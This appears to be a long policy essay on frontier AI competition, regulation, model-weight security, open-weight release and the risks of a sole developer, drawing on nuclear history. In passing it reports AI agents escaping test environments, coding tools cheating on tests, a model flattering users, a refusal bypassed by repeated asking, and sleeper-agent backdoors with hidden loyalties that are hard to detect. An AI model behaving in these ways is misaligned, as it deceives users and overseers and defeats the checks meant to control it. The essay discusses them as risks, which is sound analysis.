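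In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Gan's model gives this argument limited support. If one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That 18-point fall is about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves, which is close to a proportional share for one lab out of three. The result depends on the size of the prize, and in some versions of the model the rivals speed up a little instead.

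A clause that lets a company lower its safety standards to match its rivals' could in principle discourage them from lowering theirs first, much as the threat of retaliation supports restraint in a repeated game. But this works only if retaliation would hurt the company that lowered its standards first. That company might lose little if its more careful competitors became careless too, and the public would be in more danger.

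Testing times have also become shorter. Brundage reports that in 2025, according to companies' published accounts of their models, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. He acknowledges that practice may have made testing quicker, but argues that if this were the whole explanation, companies would now fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and programmers reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and similar tools cheated on coding problems.

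This is suggestive evidence of competitive pressure, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the number of rivals, because the same companies were also spending more, attracting more customers and improving their models faster. A sole developer with impatient investors might also have shortened its tests.

### Speed or caution

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume that a faster race could make the world safer. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, during a long period in which governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period before AGI, giving governments fewer chances to misjudge one another. AGI might then help leaders make fewer mistakes in a crisis by forecasting how each side would react to sanctions,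 a blockade or a military exercise.

Brundage thinks haste makes such crises more likely. Developers don't yet know how to understand or reliably control their systems, so having less time leads to more errors at release. Governments that hurry to use AI in their armed forces could also start what he calls a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Automated trading caused a sudden stock market crash in a similar way in 2010.

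Kreps worries mainly about wars that start from misjudgement, while Brundage also worries about accidents, misuse and loss of control, which don't become less likely when governments understand one another. Kreps also assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through signs such as published tests and the scale of computing. The race weakens this assumption because a company with a valuable lead has a reason to hide it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

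Kreps expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, shortening it further gains little, whereas an extra year could be very useful for safety research. Kreps's stronger point is that governments should be able to see one another's progress, but they could arrange that without speeding up AI development.

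### Rules that bind every developer

If the danger comes from undercutting, a government could forbid it and leave the number of developers alone. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of how much this might reduce the risk. Suppose the law requires every team to have a safety level of at least m, and everyone trusts the law to work. With enmity at 1, the runner-up can no longer threaten to go below m, so the leader can choose a safety level of m plus its lead. The expected risk is then (1 − m) − (1 − mⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). The table again uses µ = 1.

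| Teams | No minimum | Minimum safety of 0.5 | Minimum safety of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 83% | 34% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 12% |

In this model, ten teams with a minimum s of 0.5 are safer than two with no minimum. An enforceable standard improves safety in the model more than any cut in the number of teams that still leaves at least two. But the standard has to apply to results, because s is the actual chance that the AI works as intended. Governments can much more easily check how much a company spends on safety or which procedures it follows.

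In Gan's model, if a rule made every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, labs would also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If a rule also limited their speed, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect between states. Making a technology safer can tempt states to use more dangerous versions of it, which can cancel or even outweigh the benefit.

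Current American laws mostly require openness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure about every 15 minutes. A company that only has to publish a framework can still include a clause about matching its rivals.

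Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Outside auditors could discover that a company had quietly lowered its standards. But the leading developers release new flagship models every few months, so a company may release several before an annual audit finds the change.

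The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the law doesn't cover the period before release, when rivals can't examine a model either.

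None of these laws limits how fast companies develop AI, although some industry leaders say they want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead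 and police themselves. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might still reduce accidents at whatever speed the companies choose.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could also break competition law, because an agreement to delay better products resembles a cartel. Gan suggests that regulators could distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. Other critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

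Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think ordinary arms control can't work for AI because its civilian and military uses are almost identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets. The cartel would instead set standards that make military AI recognisable, such as special hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, keep access to valuable markets, or get public help with the costs of compliance.

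As described, the cartel would make weapons easier to identify but wouldn't slow the race to build better models. It could also adopt rules about testing or speed, and shut anyone who refused out of its markets. This would be easiest with a few large members that could watch one another. The rules would have less effect on developers outside the group, who might gain customers by offering what the cartel forbade.

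States could also offer a rival technology in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcement because each side would lose something by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

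All these arrangements depend on detecting developers that cheat. If a team could secretly go slightly below the minimum safety level, it could overtake the leader. Once the others suspected this, they would go lower too, and the minimum would soon stop constraining anyone. The number of developers still matters under a common rule, because each additional developer is another that might cheat. If each has a 5 per cent chance of cheating undetected, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with two developers and 40 per cent with ten.

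## Theft, copying and open release

Limiting the number of frontier developers, or binding them all to a rule, works only while nobody else can get the same capability. Others can steal a model's weights, learn the methods behind it, train their own model on its answers, download a similar model that another developer has released, or wait until the capability is cheap. Merging developers could make some of these routes harder but would leave others open.

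### How a capability leaves its developer

A thief inside a developer's network could send a file as large as Kimi K3's weights over a one-gigabit connection in about six hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take 26 days, and someone might notice. An insider could avoid the cap by copying the weights to a hard drive. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the American frontier developers as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them through spies or hackers. This judgement about access doesn't establish that anyone has taken a frontier model.

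Methods are harder to guard because engineers can carry them in their heads. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that within a few years such secrets would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought a spy could pick them up at San Francisco parties. At least one theft has been proven. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. But someone who steals a method still needs the chips to use it.

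Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, requires only a customer account. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but any answer it sells to an honest customer could also be used for training, so it can fully prevent distillation only by not selling access to the model.

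If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far such models trail the best closed models at cyberattacks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each also had to attack a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In the network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-guarded company.

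Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months was for Z.ai's next model, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. The latest average across all subjects is still the four months that Epoch AI reported in May. It corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Falling prices then bring a capability to people who could not afford it before. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the 13-fold yearly fall in price with a test of PhD-level science. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, could score 75 per cent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling less than fivefold a year. These are prices for running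 a model, so they show how quickly more people can afford a capability, but not how quickly a newcomer could train a frontier model.

Some users won't need to pay a provider. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If these lags hold, something only the leading companies' models can do today will be possible with a downloaded model by mid-2027, and on a home computer by the end of that year.

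### Atomic spies and uranium

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single national project under wartime secrecy, yet it leaked badly. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) reports a Soviet estimate that spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Much of the gain came from a tip in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, which Soviet scientists might otherwise not have learned until August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

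Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and expects AI developers with equally good security to do no better. The Soviet Union did have unusual advantages, since it was an American ally and many of its spies were committed communists. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, that the Manhattan Project needed scarce scientists too badly to be selective, and that its leaders cared more about avoiding domestic political oversight than about preventing espionage. It also concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without any spying.

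Efforts to keep the atomic bomb secret also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report, sentence by sentence, and learned of a technical problem with reactors because censors had removed a mention of it from the second edition. The most valuable secret was that a bomb would work, which the United States revealed at Hiroshima. An AI company reveals the same kind of secret whenever it releases a model with a new ability, because its competitors then know that money spent on developing that ability won't be wasted.

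Spies could steal the bomb's design, however, but not the factories needed to build it. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which mainly separated uranium, took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work took about 8 per cent. The Soviet Union therefore still faced most of the expense after it had the design. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and the Soviet programme was so short of it that uranium captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. This control could not last, because low-grade ore is plentiful. After the war, small teams also built centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

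Some of these controls have a counterpart in AI:

| Nuclear control | Nearest AI counterpart | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Denying rivals ore and enrichment plants | Export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them | Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one |
| Weighing and recording fissile material | Counting the chips in data centres | Weights have no such check, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place |
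| Keeping bomb designs secret | Keeping training methods secret | Engineers change employers, and new products reveal what is possible |
| Guarding finished bombs | Guarding the weights | A thief with one copy can make any number of others |

Chip controls can therefore help limit who trains frontier models, but they do much less to limit who uses existing ones.

### Whether one project would keep its secrets better

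Forethought gives arguments on both sides. A single Western project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the US government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Some weak points also increase with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of companies.

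The last point could matter a great deal if a government expanded the project to win a race. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and, because turnover was high, about 500,000 in total. If each employee had a one in 2,000 chance each year of passing secrets to a foreign power, three companies with 100 employees each would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one leak a year. A merged project with 1,000 employees would have a 39 per cent chance. If only 100 of them had access to the weights, the chance of losing the weights this way would fall to 5 per cent. The number of people with access therefore matters more than the number of organisations, though strictly limiting access would also slow the research.

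One of the replies to Forethought argues the opposite. Companies differ in how seriously they take security, and a thief can pick the weakest. The reply gives an example with numbers it acknowledges are invented. A hacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a single project. If the hacker's effort is spread across three companies, the chance at each might fall to 33 per cent, but the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. By the same reasoning, each of the three would have to keep the hacker's chance below about 21 per cent for them to be as safe together as the single project.

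This calculation assumes that the three companies have equally good models and that break-ins are independent. If one company is well ahead, stealing from the others is worth less. If all three rely on the same flawed software, the same attack may work on all of them, so three targets would be little worse than one. The merged project might also reach a dangerous capability earlier by pooling chips, which would leave its guards less time to prepare.

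Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would want them more, and it can't tell which effect is larger. It expects a merger to protect weights better against terrorists and small states than against China, which is among the most capable thieves and has the strongest motive. That seems right, but a government could get this benefit without a merger by requiring the same strict security of every company as a condition of staying in business. The companies have so much revenue at stake that they would probably pay for it.

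Better security in the United States would also have a limited effect while other developers publish comparable weights a few months later. It would lengthen that lag only to the extent that those developers rely on theft, leaks or distillation, and outsiders can't measure that reliance well. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, worried about a more extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AI before anyone can build safe AI. At the time, small teams were reproducing the leaders' results with far fewer resources, and a strong tradition of openness among researchers spread knowledge quickly. The leading companies have since become much more secretive, but the small lag of open models suggests that secrecy has not kept others far behind.

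### When the most optimistic developer decides

If several developers have the same dangerous capability and any of them can release it, whether it gets released depends on the developer who most favors release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors named this the unilateralist's curse. Unlike the accident problem, in which each developer takes a separate gamble, this risk arises because developers judge the same decision differently.

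Suppose that releasing a model would do harm, with a net value of −1. Each developer independently estimates this value, correctly on average but with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly release it 16 per cent of the time. With n developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is 58 per cent for five and 82 per cent for ten, even though none of them is careless or malicious.

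By the same arithmetic, several developers are better than one when releasing the model would do good. If the true value of release is +1, a single developer wrongly withholds the model 16 per cent of the time, while five developers almost never all withhold it.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 16% | 16% |
| Five developers, any of which can release | 58% | 0.01% |
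| Five developers, by majority vote | 3% | 3% |

Five developers that vote do better than one on both counts because their errors tend to cancel out. In this example, the danger comes from each developer's freedom to act alone, and a binding joint decision would reduce that danger more than a merger would. The advantage of voting would be smaller in practice because developers read much of the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes.

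A developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but published weights can't be taken back, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority for release. A vote would also have to include the developers most inclined to release. Companies behind the leaders have a commercial reason to publish, because giving models away can win them users and attention, and they may also see the risks as smaller. If every American company agreed to keep a capability private, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot could still publish it.

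### Attackers, defenders and the time between them

The case for restriction starts with a developer's limited control over a model after publishing it. The developer can't watch for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, though this is often unnecessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

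Defenders of openness reply that the people under attack need good models too. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety work requires. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Restriction also gives whoever controls access a lot of power over everyone else.

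Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. A test from October 2026 supports him on speed. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can make users less safe until they install it. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If that cost fell as fast as test prices have, it would be under $100 within a year.

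The Firefox attacks would work only on users who didn't yet have the fix, which makes a stronger case for delay than for permanent restriction. If defenders get a capable model first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This is why AISI describes the lag of open models as a preparation window. The window is now four to seven months, which is enough for a browser maker that updates its users' software automatically but short for a hospital with old equipment. The White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for their hacking ability, reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, so it can't lengthen the window.

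Delay helps less against biological misuse than against hacking. Semafor notes that people can remove a model's safeguards against both. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time. A few months' warning would rarely be enough, and a defender can't prepare for every pathogen someone might design. The case for keeping a capability in few hands permanently is therefore much stronger for designing pathogens than for finding software flaws. A developer could remove dangerous biological material from a model's training data before publishing the weights, but this would work only if every developer that publishes comparable weights did the same.

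## The dangers of a sole developer

Restricting a dangerous capability to a few people protects the public from misuse by others, but not from misuse by those few. If one organisation did all frontier training, its leaders, or the government that oversees it, could try to use AI to take lasting control of a country. Nuclear proliferation theory offers little help with this risk, because nuclear weapons can't do the work of governing, whereas advanced AI could do much of it.

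### Why coups fail, and how AI could change that

Anyone who seizes power needs the cooperation of thousands of people. When Wolfgang Kapp's troops took Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the elite units they were counting on refused to attack, and the coup collapsed in three days.

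Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader can replace the people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 key people, each with an 80 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If obedient AI systems take over 15 of the jobs, only five people need to comply, and the chance rises to 33 per cent.

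| People the plot still needs | Each complies 80% of the time | Each complies 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 36% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 1 | 80% | 95% |

Officers don't decide independently whether to obey an illegal order, since one officer's refusal makes it easier for the next to refuse. Copies of one AI model would behave even more alike and would probably all obey or all refuse. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how the developer trains the model to respond to such orders. Reliable training to refuse could make a coup harder than it is now, because the bribes and threats that work on officers would have no effect on the model.

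A plotter could also leave the model's public rules intact and secretly train it to serve one person. Armies and ministries would adopt the model after it passed its tests, and the hidden loyalty would take effect only when the plotter sent a signal. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that the basic technique works. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

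A tester who doesn't know the signal that triggers a model's hidden loyalty has little hope of guessing it. If the signal is a sequence of four words from a list of 2,000, trying all 16 trillion possibilities at a million a second would take about six months. With five words it would take a thousand years. Testers might instead find the loyalty in the training records or the model's internal workings, but they would need the developer's permission to examine them. Once AI systems do most of the research, a model with a hidden loyalty could build it into its successors while few people were watching.

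A plotter gains most when nobody else has comparable AI, which for Davidson and colleagues means systems that can plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers or persuade people. A court, an opposition party or a loyal army unit with equally good AI would have a better chance of spotting the plot and resisting it. With a sole developer, no such system exists outside the project, and hardly anyone outside has the skill to check the project's models. A head of government now depends on companies for AI, and the executives who run those companies have no army. A national project would put AI and the army under one chain of command.

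Having several developers also puts more people in a position to try to seize power. If the head of each frontier project is equally likely to try, five projects produce five times as many attempts as one. Five projects are then safer than one only if each attempt is less than a fifth as likely to succeed. That is plausible while the other four developers have systems nearly as good, but much less so if one developer is far ahead.

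All this is a forecast. Nobody has attempted a coup with AI labour, and armies still consist of people. Governments would have to hand over much of their work to AI before such a coup was possible, and legislators could set conditions on the handover.

### The case against a single Western project

In Forethought's note on merging the Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson weigh this danger against the possible benefits. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies and to concentrate power, though they aren't sure how large either effect would be. They can't tell whether it would intensify the race with China or make the model weights harder to steal.

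Pooling the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead. A longer lead would let the merged project slow down later, when AI was between human level and superintelligence and caution mattered most. But China might merge its own developers, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The merged project could also become bureaucratic and have fewer new ideas. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

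The domestic benefit of having a sole developer may also be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, regulators could restrain separate companies without merging them, and competition can sometimes improve safety.

Power would become more concentrated with a sole developer, partly because it could keep its best systems for itself. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to them. A sole developer would also work more closely with the government than any of five companies could, because the president's time is limited. This would make the developer and the government less independent of each other.

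Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they call the overall question very unclear. The merged project could have rules limiting its powers, but they have not seen a plan robust enough to hold once the project became very powerful. A sole developer can also ignore its customers and reverse a policy without losing them to a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between the two.

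Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger of AI projects is not inevitable, though some people favour planning a good one now because they think it is. High costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI cost 40 to develop and brought in revenue of 100, two projects that split the market would each cover their costs, but three would not. Governments can also get involved without a merger, through contracts and partnerships, as they do with weapons manufacturers.

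Whether a merger is worthwhile depends largely on how likely loss of control is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance that it leads to catastrophe below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger cut this chance by a fifth but added 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would expect the merger to reduce it by 2 points, less than the 3 points of added dictatorship risk, while someone who put it at 30 per cent would expect a reduction of 6 points. The break-even point is 15 per cent, so two people could agree about a merger's effects and still disagree about whether to have one.

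### Whether a few firms would be much better

The alternative to a monopoly may be only two or three American companies, all under the same president. They could collude, or one could pull so far ahead as AI sped up its research that the others no longer mattered, even without a merger.

Forethought shares this worry and suggests ways to limit a leader's advantage. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, and the law could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The law could also require it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips.) If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this last rule would keep rivals at most about a year behind, and that limit would automatically shrink to about five weeks if progress became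 ten times faster.

These measures only work if a government is willing to impose them on its most valuable company. They also don't protect against a president who pressures every company at once. Still, one person would find it harder to use three companies for their own purposes than a single company, because three sets of executives and employees could refuse or talk to the press. This advantage is modest and shrinks as AI replaces employees.

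### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. It made less use of this advantage than a pessimist might have predicted. It had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union nevertheless tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain as a warning, but the planes carried no atomic bombs and were not equipped to drop them. He supplied West Berlin by air, and the blockade ended in May 1949.

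Truman also limited his own armed forces by refusing in 1948 to give them custody of the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. But the 1946 law in which Congress created the commission also cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Allies that join an American-led AI project could be cut off in the same way once the United States no longer needs them.

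This record is weak evidence that a sole AI developer would show similar restraint. Truman also had practical reasons to avoid a preventive war. Unlike the bomb, AI would be useful for gaining power at home, and a developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month.

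### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They thought inspectors could not reliably police national programmes, since the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. The authority would spread its plants over many countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

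The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June. He added a rule that no member of the Security Council could veto punishments for violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted all states to ban nuclear weapons and destroy any they had before negotiating controls, and he wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union didn't agree to it.

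This was a commitment problem on both sides. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether Stalin was still building his own, as he in fact was. Soviet leaders also expected to be outvoted in an authority where most members sided with Washington. The United States made trust even less likely by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. A more generous offer would probably not have helped, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

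A sole AI developer that offered to share control would face the same problem, and it would be harder to solve. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a bomb, but they can't confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a file. The best time for such an offer is probably before anyone has a monopoly, because then no side has to give one up and each can still imagine losing the race.

### Decisions that belong to one person

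After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his permission. The rule restrained his generals, but it also became the basis of the president's authority today to order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this power with that of AI chief executives, who can each decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. She notes that the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse the model.

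Gibbons sees the comparison as a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans polled are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

The chief executive of a sole developer would in one respect be less constrained than a president ordering a nuclear launch. The president's order has to pass through officers who know what it means, and any of them might refuse. The executive could change what a model does by changing its training, and most of the staff might never learn of it. Requiring a second person to approve such changes would help only if that person could examine the model and didn't owe their job to the executive.

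### Designs for a safer single project

Forethought suggests that a central body could do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and the central body would have no direct control over how people used its models.

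If the body broke the rules by keeping its best model to itself, the companies might be slow to notice. They could go to court or to Congress, but they would depend on the body for their next model, which would give them a reason to keep quiet. Copies of the weights would put the companies in a stronger position, since they could keep operating after a dispute and search the model for hidden loyalties. But each copy would be another target for thieves. The companies would also lose the staff who know how to train a frontier model, so a threat to start a rival project would become less believable every year.

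An international project would answer to several governments. Its voting rules could be modelled on those of Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member at first held 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had. The United States could therefore block a decision but not impose one. In an AI project, a vote would have force only if the members could also withhold something the project needed, such as money, chips or electricity.

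The country that hosts the data centres would be the hardest to restrain, because its police and soldiers could seize them. The members could follow the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme and spread the data centres among themselves, so no host would have all the chips. They could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among several governments. That would protect the stored weights but might not protect a running model, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to run it and the host controls the building. If China stayed out, the race between the superpowers would continue.

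Under public ownership, the government could stop a project that broke its rules, but courts, legislators, voters and the project's own staff would have to stop the government. All of them would probably know less about the project's AI than the officials in charge.

### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

American politicians and commentators have recently begun to debate public ownership seriously. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give a public fund half of each of the largest AI companies. The fund would have voting shares and as many board seats as the private owners, so the government could block decisions that hurt the public. It would also pay money to every American. Sanders argues that the public has a claim to the companies because they trained their models on humanity's collective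 knowledge, mostly without permission.

Others would go further and nationalize AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that both companies' founders promised to put humanity first and then gave in to market incentives. Even Sam Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

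Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing deals. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows dangers for free speech. In his view, ordinary taxes and general regulations could deal with the concerns behind these plans.

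Thierer's argument about innovation is weaker when the concern is catastrophe, because slower progress at the frontier might make everyone safer. His concern about freedom is more serious. If one fund owned half of every company, whoever chose its directors would have influence over all American frontier development. The companies could still make separate mistakes and check one another's models, but they would be less politically independent. Sanders left the details to his bill, and how it chose those directors would matter as much as the size of the stake. The president would gain power if he could dismiss directors at will, while long fixed terms and confirmation by Congress would limit his power.

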